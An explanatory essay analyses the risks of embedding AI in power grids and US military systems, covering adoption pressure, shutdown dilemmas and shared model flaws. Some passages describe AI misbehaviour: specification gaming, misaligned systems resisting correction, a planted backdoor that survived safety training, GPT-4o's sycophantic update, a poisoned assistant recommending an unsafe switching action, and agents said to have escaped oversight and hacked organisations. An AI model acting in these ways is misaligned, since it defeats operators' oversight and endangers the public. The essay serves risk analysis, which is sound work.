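# The double bind of embedding AI in critical infrastructure and military systems

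## What the double bind is

Critical infrastructure means services whose loss would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, communications, transport, finance and health care. The companies and public bodies that run these services are building artificial intelligence (AI) into them, and armed forces are building it into intelligence analysis and planning. Some of that AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or operators intended.

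A double bind is a choice in which both options carry serious risk. The operator of an essential system can face two of them, years apart. It must first decide whether to embed AI in the system, knowing that rivals and attackers may use AI even if it does not. If it embeds the AI, it may later have to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to keep the AI running or switch it off when the service already relies on it. "Double bind" is a convenient label for this argument and does not belong to any particular author. The second choice has a close precursor in *Un-unpluggability*, a post on the LessWrong forum about why systems become hard to shut down. The post grew out of a question from policymakers about whether we can just unplug an AI that gets too dangerous.

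### One grid operator, two choices

A grid operator keeps electricity supply and demand in balance across a region. In *Control Room of the Future*, a set of slides from the US national laboratory NLR, Choi (2026) divides the control room's work into forecasting, scheduling, dispatch and restoring service quickly after a fault. Dispatch means deciding how much each power station should generate and sending the instructions. The instructions go to operational technology, the controllers that run turbines, switches, pumps and valves, so a mistake in dispatch has physical effects. The US standards agency NIST defines operational technology as "programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment". *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the US infrastructure security agency CISA and its foreign partners,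 adopts this wording.

Now suppose a supplier offers an AI that could do the dispatching itself. Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, as Wilden reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026). ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) for bringing such tools closer to real time, where their recommendations could help control-room staff decide faster at critical moments. Handing over dispatch goes well beyond recommendations and is the hypothetical part of this case.

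| The operator's choice | If the AI is sound | If the AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Embed it | Faster, cheaper dispatch, though staff get less practice at doing it by hand | A system with the wrong objective steers power stations, perhaps unnoticed for a long time |
| Refrain | The operator forgoes the gains and may fall behind rivals, or behind attackers who use AI | The operator avoids this failure, though a neighbouring grid that embedded the AI could still pass trouble on |

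The operator has to pick a row without knowing which column it is in. A regional monopoly probably feels less pressure from rivals than an army does. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of Defense states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quotes this line. Ranking the risks this way settles whether to adopt a system, but not what to do if it starts to look wrong after adoption.

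Suppose the grid operator goes ahead and, two years later, the AI runs reserves lower during a heatwave than any human dispatcher would. It may have found an efficient plan that the engineers do not yet understand, or it may be pursuing the wrong goal. The engineers may not be able to tell which from the logs. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did, or why. The staff have also dispatched very little by hand in those two years, and CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

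| The operator's choice | If the AI is sound | If the AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it running | Service carries on, and the alarm proves false | The wrong objective goes on steering the grid, and the damage grows |
| Switch it off | Needless disruption while out-of-practice staff take over | The AI does no further harm, but the operator still pays for the disruption |

A simple calculation shows how the decision to embed an AI affects the later decision about whether to withdraw it. Let *p* be the probability, given the odd behaviour, that the AI is misaligned. Let *H* be the harm from leaving a misaligned AI in charge, and *W* the harm from withdrawing the AI, whether or not it is misaligned. The expected harm is *pH* from keeping it running and *W* from switching it off, so switching it off is better when *p* is greater than *W/H*. If *H* is 100 and *W* is 5, withdrawal is justified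 when *p* is above 5%. If *W* is 40, the threshold rises to 40%, so an operator who thinks the AI is 35% likely to be misaligned should, by this calculation, leave it in charge of the grid.

The numbers are invented and the model is crude; for example, it ignores the option of waiting for more evidence. Even so, the more a service depends on an AI, the more evidence it takes to justify stopping that AI. A fallback that keeps the service running without the AI, perhaps at a reduced level, lowers *W* and so makes it reasonable to stop the AI on weaker suspicion.

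### Misalignment, ordinary error and sabotage

When an AI running a power grid causes a blackout, the blackout alone does not show which of several possible faults was responsible. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, a column by Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University, describes a grid AI that meets conditions it has never seen and concludes that cutting off power to a region is "optimal", even though cascading failures may follow. If the AI misjudged how much power the region needed, it made an ordinary error. If someone had fed false readings to its sensors, which is another of Bailey's scenarios, the cause was sabotage. If the AI read the situation correctly but its objective gave too little weight to the people in that region, it was misaligned. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes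 similar causes for military software that advises commanders: adversarial compromise, corrupt or outdated data, and misalignment.

In 1991 a software timing fault caused a Patriot missile battery to miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. CNAS uses the case as an example of unreliability. The Patriot had no wrong goal. Engineers can check what conventional software will do by tracing its explicit rules. They cannot check a neural network this way, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules. CNAS then gives three ways in which misalignment differs from unreliability.

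Greater capability can make the problem worse. It can correct a power grid dispatch AI's bad forecasts, but if the AI has learned to cut costs at the expense of reserves, greater capability also makes it better at finding reserves to cut.

Tests can miss a wrong objective because it may happen to produce the right behaviour under test conditions and the wrong behaviour only when conditions change. For a grid, that could well be during an emergency.

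A misaligned AI's errors are also more likely to compound. An unreliable system may later correct its mistakes, whereas a misaligned one may keep acting towards the same wrong end and counteract attempts to correct it. This matters most once the AI is in service, because delay then does more harm. The risk also depends heavily on the kind of AI. A demand forecaster that outputs a number has no obvious means of resisting correction, while a system that can change settings and send messages might.

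These arguments are about how misalignment would behave, and they do not show how often it occurs on power grids or anywhere else. CNAS acknowledges that researchers have so far observed more severe misalignment in experiments than in deployment.

The distinction between misalignment and sabotage is less clear. A model that an attacker has tampered with may act just like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools detect both. The practical difference is that misalignment can arise in training without an attacker, so a grid operator could keep every intruder out and still have a misaligned model.

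It arises in training by two main routes. The first is specification gaming, in which a system meets the goal its developers specified in a way that defeats the purpose. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked to the watchers like a successful grasp. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its US, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives an infrastructure example. An AI told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a reboot.

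In goal misgeneralisation, the specified goal is correct, but the system learns a different one that happened to coincide with it during training. Researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the far right. The agent reached the coin every time, but when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand edge. A dispatch AI could fail in the same way if one import line always had spare capacity in its training data. It might learn to rely on that line instead of to keep the region supplied, and nobody would see the difference until the line was full.

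The remedies also differ. A better measure of success would have helped with the robotic arm but not with the coin agent, whose reward was already correct. That agent needed training on courses with the coin in other places.

### How much authority the AI has

Both tables treat embedding AI as a yes-or-no choice. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) rejects that framing and says the problem is how to limit and supervise an AI's autonomy, and who answers for it. This is a good objection because much of the harm in the right-hand columns depends on the AI's authority, meaning what it may do without a person's approval.

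Authority matters more as the technology changes. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift in power-systems research from models that forecast or optimise towards agents. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools or equipment to reach a goal. In the dispatch case, it could have any of four levels of authority:

1. **Advice.** The AI recommends a dispatch plan, and staff decide what to do and do it themselves.
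2. **Drafting code or plans.** The AI writes the schedule or the control script, and staff check it and put it into effect.
3. **Acting after approval.** The AI sends the instructions to power stations itself, once a person has agreed to them.
4. **Acting alone.** The AI sends the instructions, and staff watch or find out afterwards.

Argonne National Laboratory presents its GridMind system as an example of advice, because it explains its reasoning and makes recommendations to control-room staff without replacing them. The four levels condense longer scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five, defined by the user's role, such as collaborator or approver. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also has five, running from decision support to delegated authority, but bases them on how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept, regardless of what the AI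 can do. It emphasises reversibility. A programmer can undo an agent's change to a code repository, but nobody can undo a command that an industrial chemical process has already carried out. Dispatch falls between those examples, since staff can countermand an instruction to a power station but cannot undo a blackout.

Giving the AI little authority reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives the example of a misreported voltage limit that passes into a dispatch decision, which can happen even if the AI only supplies information. The paper proposes having trusted engineering software produce the numbers and checking every result against physical and operational limits before it reaches staff. That should catch many ordinary errors, but not necessarily a plan that respects every limit while serving the wrong aim. Human approval can also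 fail, since a dispatcher who approves hundreds of sensible instructions in a shift may not really read the next one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to keep users from disengaging and giving "meaningless approvals" as an open question.

Expert advice for now favours the lower levels. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) would let agents prepare drafts, write scripts and run simulations for review, but not make grid-operating decisions on their own. CISA advises limiting AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, and says large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would confine agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. *SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure,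 is somewhat more permissive. For high-risk or irreversible actions, it would by default give AI limited, observable and reversible authority and keep a human fallback.

A grid operator that followed this advice today would turn the supplier down or use the AI only as an adviser. So the double bind matters only if something pushes operators up the scale anyway. CNAS sees that pressure growing in national security, where giving a more capable system wider access and a direct connection to command systems makes it more useful.

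### The claims the argument needs

One uneasy grid operator does not make a danger to society. The full argument needs a chain of claims, each of which could be false:

1. Competition, cost and the need for speed lead operators and armed forces to give AI growing authority over essential systems.
2. Some of that AI is misaligned in ways that testing does not catch.
3. Operators share models, suppliers and updates, so one flaw can reach many systems at once.
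4. When one system fails, others that depend on it fail in turn.
5. A misaligned AI could time or coordinate failures so that they do more damage than accidents would.
6. In military use, an AI's error could lead to escalation before people correct it.
7. Once a service depends on an AI, withdrawing the AI causes serious harm.
8. Better design, fallbacks and recovery plans do not remove these risks at a price that operators and governments will pay.

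Four of the claims would together be enough to trap a single operator: pressure to adopt AI, undetected misalignment, heavy losses from withdrawal, and the lack of an affordable safeguard. If each is 80% likely and independent of the others, all four are true only about 41% of the time. Shared flaws and spreading failures determine whether the trap affects a whole country or just one company's customers. Military escalation is a separate way for the stakes to rise, and a person could accept it while doubting everything about power grids. Deliberate coordination by an AI is the most speculative claim, and the argument does not depend on it. An affordable safeguard could remove the double bind. If the grid operator can afford to keep a well-practised crew dispatching by hand, *W* stays small, and switching off a suspect AI is not a hard decision.

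## Where AI is embedded and what drives its spread

The first claim in that chain is that competition, cost and speed lead operators and armed forces to give AI growing authority. This combines the spread of AI with growth in its authority, which can happen separately. AI can be widely used only to draft emails, or it can have a lot of authority in one small unit. By late 2026 AI has clearly spread, above all in the US military, but its authority has grown less evenly. In most reported uses it still only advises or drafts. The clearest exception is on the US Army's computer networks, where agents have begun to work on live systems.

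### Power, water, telecoms and finance

Operators of civilian infrastructure seem to use AI mainly for monitoring and prediction. In HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, the security analyst Anna Corsaro describes utilities that look for unusual behaviour on the grid, industrial plants that predict equipment failures and emergency call centres that sort incoming reports. Two of Corsaro's other examples, balancing electrical load and coordinating traffic, are closer to operating equipment, though the AI may only produce a plan for staff to carry out. Corsaro gives no counts, so the article doesn't show how common each use is.

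These industries automated long before they used AI, so automation alone is weak evidence that they use it. Control software has adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds for decades, and pumps in a water network start and stop as tank levels change. That software follows written rules, but learned models sometimes act on their own too. A bank's fraud model can decline a card payment without anyone's approval, and some mobile operators let software retune radio settings. A single decision of this kind does little damage, and the bank or phone company can usually reverse it. An AI that decided how much power each station in a region produces would have far more authority.

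Businesses more widely are adopting AI agents before they have rules for them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The survey was not specific to infrastructure, and a water utility may well be more cautious than the companies surveyed.

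An AI can also have more influence than its formal level of authority suggests. Corsaro argues that a tool that starts out making recommendations can become the real decision-maker as staff get used to its output, even though no one decided that it should. Staff can also go beyond policy by using what *SoK* calls shadow AI, meaning tools used without approval or records, perhaps to troubleshoot a fault or write code.

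*SoK* also gives an example of how an AI whose formal role is only to advise can influence what operators do. A grid company gives its staff an AI assistant that searches manuals and incident records. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, causing the assistant to recommend a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it. The cause here is sabotage, but a misaligned assistant could get a bad recommendation accepted in the same way.

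### The US military

Officials at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, talk openly about how widely the department uses AI. Their statements make it possible to place its main systems roughly on the four-level scale of authority.

| System | Purpose | Level of authority in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Chatbots for office work | Advice and drafting |
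| Maven Smart System | Merges intelligence and speeds up targeting | Advice to commanders |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | Work on the Army's computer networks | Acting on live networks, with people checking the work |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned headquarters for drones and robots | None yet |

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a web portal that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. The first was Google's Gemini. In August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three may be used with sensitive but unclassified information. The ChatGPT version supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and its suggested uses include filling in travel forms.

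Officials' figures for the number of users are inconsistent. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reports that the defence official James Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* gives 1.5 million daily users for June, three times Mazol's count of near-daily users. Even on Mazol's numbers, more than half the workforce has at least tried the portal. Mazol said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of Trump's second term.

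Sources also disagree about what those people can build with it. Harper cites an official's statement from earlier in the year that staff had created 100,000 agents. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google, puts the total at more than half a million. Yet *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous official who said in September, "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents." An API, or application programming interface, lets other software call a model directly. Without one, a model cannot easily read someone's inbox or start a task in another program. The official claimed to get as much done in 20 minutes at home with a paid chatbot as in four hours on government systems.

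Both accounts could be right if most of the agents in the large totals are customised chatbots that follow saved instructions inside the portal. Many of those would not count as agents in the stricter sense of systems that take a series of actions with tools, so half a million agents may together have very little authority. That could change, since Mazol also said the department would put frontier models, the most capable ones available, on its secret and top-secret networks.

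Maven is used much closer to combat. Palantir makes it, and it now runs on models such as ChatGPT and Grok, after the department removed Anthropic's. Mazol said that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, a period that included the war against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Its uses now extend beyond targeting to logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). According to Croxton (2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

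Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Stanley presents AI as a way for leaders to make better decisions faster, which would make Maven an adviser. But staff who have to approve targets at that pace may have little time to question any one of them. The total does not show how many of the targets Maven proposed or how carefully people checked them, so it is evidence of speed and scale, not of lost control. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes an agent-based tool that is meant to be faster still, and reports persistent concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

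Army Cyber Command has gone furthest in letting AI act. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for cyber work, starting with a few roles such as data engineer. By October the team had mapped out an entire unit of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents first train in a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from real systems, and then work on the Army's part of the live defence network. People check the agents' work and retrain them before moving on to the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said it treats an agent like a new human operator, who is allowed to do only limited work at first.

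Eubank also said the command plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". This fits the first claim's prediction that authority will grow, though the process is more careful than the claim suggests. The command widens an agent's permissions as the agent proves itself, much as an employer does with staff. But an agent that behaves well under close supervision may not do so under looser supervision. Eubank said that none of the command's agents had yet strayed, but by then agents from leading AI companies had escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations.

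In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone and robot programmes. The command does not exist yet, but a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its first working capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's name is little guide to how much authority the machines will have, because its mission statement is about building cheap unmanned equipment in large numbers, and a person can still decide everything an unmanned drone attacks.

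### China and Israel

Much less is public about other armed forces. The Decoder reports that Georgetown University researchers reviewed thousands of procurement requests from China's People's Liberation Army. The requests covered AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking, deepfake propaganda and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. Such requests are good evidence of what an army wants but weaker evidence of what it has in service, and they rarely establish how much a finished system may do without approval.

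According to The Decoder, Israel spent years using AI to sift intercepted communications before its war against Iran. This is analysis, at the low end of the scale, but AI that selects which messages an analyst reads has some influence over what the analyst concludes.

Because this evidence is thin, US planners have to guess how fast China is giving AI authority, and in a race it feels safer to guess high.

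### Orders to adopt

In the US military, much of the pressure comes from the top. The line about "imperfect alignment" is from Hegseth's six-page memo of 9 January 2026, which sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). It appears under the heading "Speed Wins", after the words "We must accept that". Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk, but he issues orders based on this judgement.

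Hegseth wants the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". That leaves little time to test a model for a hidden wrong objective. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in law, and Hegseth names testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles. He also orders a funding review of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Future funding for AI projects depends mainly on measures of their use and effect. Rules like these make it hard to tell a commander who holds back an AI system out of caution from one who is slow to adopt it.

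Not all of the orders increase the danger, since Hegseth also requires AI systems with replaceable components, which should make it easier to remove a model that misbehaves. But the orders generally push for speed. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* reports a mandate to match the pace of the private AI sector, which lets companies that are racing each other set the department's timetable.

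The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy. The Decoder reports that it measures success by "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to a military response based on it. The Navy also plans to run language models and agents on warships, where they must keep working when an enemy jams communications. If a ship loses contact with shore, nobody there can notice its AI behaving strangely, so the crew would have to notice for themselves. Commanders are keen anyway because of the time AI could save. One Navy programme reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes.

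Some of the pressure to adopt AI is more ordinary. One official told Vincent about requiring staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn the skill. Corsaro lists several reasons for civilian operators to adopt AI: ageing equipment, staff shortages, growing complexity and customers who expect better reliability. Even without a rival, a utility that can't hire enough engineers may see AI as the only way to keep its existing service going.

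A shortage of computing power seems to be the strongest limit on the spread of AI in the military. Stanley told the September conference that "AI is getting put into everything" and called this frightening, mainly because the department lacked the capacity to run it all. The department cannot use ordinary commercial data centres to train models on classified data, and Mazol said that secure ones are very expensive. More money would relieve the shortage, and the department has asked Congress for it.

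### Using AI to defend against AI

The best argument for adopting AI is that attackers will use it whatever defenders do. *SoK* notes that frontier models can help attackers scout a network, write convincing fake messages and adapt known exploits. Army officials say that adversaries are already using AI against the United States and that it is too powerful to leave unused.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives this argument an economic basis. The three writers work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. A country that wants a new way to break codes could pay half a dozen mathematicians about a million dollars a year and, with luck, get one promising idea. Or it could spend a few hundred dollars on AI agents that generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes. Each AI idea may be far less likely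 to work, but that hardly matters if testing is cheap, because the attacker needs only one success. Defence planning, meanwhile, spans decades. The first of the Navy's new *Columbia*-class submarines should be finished in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. The paper concludes that the present US defence programme cannot keep the country secure by itself, and recommends, among other steps, bringing frontier models into national security work.

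The economic argument is persuasive for tasks like finding software flaws, where results are easy to check. Attackers can try many exploits until one works, and defenders can use the same method to find and fix the flaws first. Grid operators can't test dispatch policies by trial and error on a live grid, because a bad policy could cause a blackout. The need to defend against AI is therefore a good reason to let AI search for flaws in a utility's software, but a much weaker reason to let it dispatch the power stations.

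Speed complicates this distinction. If an AI-driven attack can spread through a network in minutes, a defender who waits for a person to approve each response may lose. This creates pressure to let defensive agents act without approval. To be useful, these agents also need wide access to the systems they protect, and an agent that can isolate an infected substation computer can also isolate a healthy one. The Army is pursuing defensive agents through Project Griffin, which aims to build a set of them and drew more than 100 proposals from industry.

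The Los Alamos paper presents both sides of the double bind. Generous and colleagues warn that a powerful AI outside human control could threaten the United States as much as a hostile state could, and they cite research in which models deceived their overseers. They also call for closer partnerships with AI companies to bring in the most capable models. These positions are consistent if falling behind is the greater danger, as Hegseth also believes. Neither document compares the two dangers in detail.

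### When adoption is a trap

A small game shows when rivalry forces both sides into a choice that leaves them worse off. Two rivals, A and B, each choose to adopt AI or refrain. A side that adopts alone gains an advantage worth 6, and the other side loses 6. If both adopt, the advantages cancel. Each side's adoption also creates an expected loss of 10 from AI failures. Suppose at first that the adopter and its rival each bear half of this loss, perhaps because they share a power grid or because a military error hurts both. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

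| Loss shared equally | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −11, 1 |
| A adopts | 1, −11 | −10, −10 |

A does better by adopting whether B refrains (1 rather than 0) or adopts (−10 rather than −11). B reasons the same way, so both adopt and end up at −10 instead of the 0 they would get if both refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about the risk would not help either side, because both already know the payoffs. They would need an agreement that let each side check the other's compliance.

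Now let the adopter bear 80% of the loss from its own AI and leave everything else as it was.

| Adopter bears 80% | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −8, −2 |
| A adopts | −2, −8 | −10, −10 |

Refraining is now the better choice for A whatever B does, so the dilemma is gone. If B also refrains, A gets 0 rather than the −2 it would get by adopting. B's adoption would still harm A, but A would get −8 by refraining and −10 by adopting too.

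Both tables follow the same rule. If *G* is the advantage, *L* is the expected loss from one side's AI and *s* is the share of that loss that falls on the adopter, then adopting changes a side's own result by *G* − *sL*, whatever the rival does. A purely self-interested side therefore adopts when *G* is greater than *sL*. With *G* at 6 and *L* at 10, it adopts when it would bear less than 60% of the loss.

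These numbers are invented, and the game leaves out any benefit that does not come at the rival's expense, such as cheaper electricity. If adoption also brings each adopter a benefit *V*, both sides adopt when *V* + *G* is greater than *sL*. They end up worse off than if neither had adopted only if *V* is smaller than *L*, so the race is a trap only when AI brings more harm than benefit overall.

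In September, Stanley responded to calls for an AI slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." This fits the first table but fits the second badly, because there the side that holds back avoids most of the damage. Which table describes military AI depends on facts that nobody has measured well. A misaligned logistics system would mostly hurt the army that runs it, while a targeting error could hurt almost anyone. Leaders' beliefs about the risk matter as much as the facts. In the second game, leaders who think the expected loss is 7 instead of 10 will put their own share at 5.6, which is less than the advantage of 6, and adopt. They will feel that their rival forced them to adopt, when they did so because they underestimated the risk.

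A utility with a regional monopoly has little to gain over rivals, so *G* is small. But if the law makes it pay for only a small part of the loss from a blackout, the rest falls mainly on its customers. *sL* is then small too, and cost savings alone may be enough to persuade the utility to adopt AI. In that case there is no dilemma between competitors, because the utility's choice doesn't depend on what rivals do.

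*G* may also be smaller than it looks. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that AI leads do not last, citing a performance gap between US and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri rejects the idea that countries should drop safety rules to win. On this view, when each country races ahead, all of them become more exposed, as in the bottom right-hand corner of the first table. If an advantage fades within a year or so while the risk lasts as long as the system stays in service, a planner thinking long term should give the advantage less weight.

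However, a lead in using models, built on data and practised staff, could last much longer than a lead that comes from having this month's best model. In his memo, Hegseth counts on two decades of operational data from combat, which he claims no other military can replicate. Abiri's figures do not show how quickly that kind of lead disappears.

### Whether a later adopter can come out ahead

Jackson's RAND paper challenges the assumption that the first to adopt AI wins. Most talk of an AI race describes a sprint, but Jackson, borrowing from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, adds a marathon that starts at the sprint's finish line. In the marathon, countries and companies collect the benefits of AI year after year while also bearing the harm from its accidents, misuse and disruption. The outcome depends on the accumulated net benefit, so good risk management becomes a way to win, even if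 it slows a competitor down.

To illustrate this, Jackson compares the winner of the sprint with a slightly more resilient runner-up that starts later but has 5% lower costs. Jackson shows the result for two of the paper's four possible futures. In one, the benefits of AI slightly exceed its costs, and the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. In the other, the costs slightly exceed the benefits, and the winner falls further into loss each year while the runner-up stays just in profit. Jackson labels the illustration notional, and the 5% is an assumption, not an estimate of what resilience achieves.

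How long the runner-up takes to catch up depends heavily on the other assumptions, as some made-up figures show. Suppose AI brings benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 96. The winner gains 4 a year, so a five-year head start puts it 20 ahead. The runner-up's costs are 5% lower, at 91.2, so it gains 8.8 a year and catches up in a little over four years. Now suppose the winner's costs are only 20. It gains 80 a year and is 400 ahead after five years. The runner-up's 5% saving is now worth only 1 a year, so it needs 400 years to catch up.

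| Winner's yearly cost (benefit is 100) | Winner's lead after five years | Runner-up's yearly gain on the winner | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 20 | 4.8 | About 4 |
| 20 | 400 | 1 | 400 |

A small edge in resilience changes who wins only when the harm from AI's failures nearly equals or exceeds AI's benefits. Jackson similarly argues that resilience matters more as the risk grows. Someone who expects AI accidents to stay small and local could accept all of Jackson's reasoning and still hurry to adopt AI. The evidence so far gives that position some support, since Jackson describes the harm from incidents to date as relatively modest and as falling largely on whoever caused them.

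In the future where AI's costs exceed its benefits, a country that never adopted AI would also end up better off than the country that won the sprint to adopt it, provided that other countries' failures did not spread to the non-adopter. Jackson expects that they would. In the worse futures, the damage crosses borders, and a country without AI suffers from other countries' failures with no benefits to offset them. Such a country would therefore still need resilience.

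Later adopters also get a more mature technology without having to recover its development costs, and they can learn from the first adopter's mistakes. This argument fits a bank or a water company quite well but an army less well, because Jackson's runner-up needs years to catch up, and an army could lose a war in that time. Hegseth could accept the whole argument for the civilian economy and still reject it for the armed forces for that reason alone.

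The objection counts against delaying adoption, but only weakly against building resilience. An army that adopts early can still test new models for longer than a month and keep its staff in practice at doing the work by hand. Longer tests would slow adoption somewhat, but keeping staff in practice mostly takes money and training time. Jackson also recommends resilience to the winners of the sprint, partly because they may have only a short time to recover what they spent before others catch up.

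## How one flaw can reach many systems at once

In the two games above, each side's AI caused a separate loss. If the rivals bought the same model, both losses could happen in the same week. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier, an update or an input. In a cascade, by contrast, one system's failure brings down others that depend on it.

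A shared flaw makes failures happen together, but it doesn't by itself raise their average number. Suppose ten utilities each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure. Together they average one failure per decade, whether they fail independently or all at once. If the failures are independent, a utility in trouble can nearly always borrow crews and import power from healthy neighbours. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, the ten utilities fail together about once a century, and none has crews to lend. A few decades without a failure would therefore be weak evidence that the risk is low.

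### Routes to a shared flaw

In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which exposes several systems to that fault. Systems might be coupled by having the same software, maintenance staff or location. For AI, the root cause might be a mistake in training, and there are at least six coupling factors.

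A flaw can reach many systems most directly through shared model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. If a model contains a wrong objective, every operator that rents the model gets the same wrong objective. The Pentagon's office portal and its Maven targeting system both use ChatGPT and Grok, so a flaw in either model could affect travel forms and target lists.

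Many operators fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), but this may leave the original flaw in place. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared two Meta models, one of which was probably derived from the other. When both models answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers planted a hidden behaviour that appeared only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove it. This shows that further training can fail to remove a hidden flaw, but because the flaw was planted, it doesn't show that such flaws arise naturally.

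An update can introduce a flaw into systems that previously worked well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model was so agreeable that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had not intended this, so it counts as mild misalignment. The company began to reverse the update three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

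Operators that choose different models may still depend on the same supplier or cloud provider. If a shared data centre fails, every model running there stops, though this is a loss of service rather than misalignment. Different suppliers can also sell models that are nearly the same. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. A customer who used one to back up the other would in effect have had a single model.

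Developers also train on similar data with similar methods. In one method, which Dung and Mai describe as a default at many companies, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. The robotic arm that fooled its watchers learned from human feedback too. Two companies that use this method could end up with the same flaw without sharing any code. Combining several safety methods helps only if they fail in different conditions. In Dung and Mai's example, ten methods that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven real methods and tentatively concluded that they fail in many of the same conditions.

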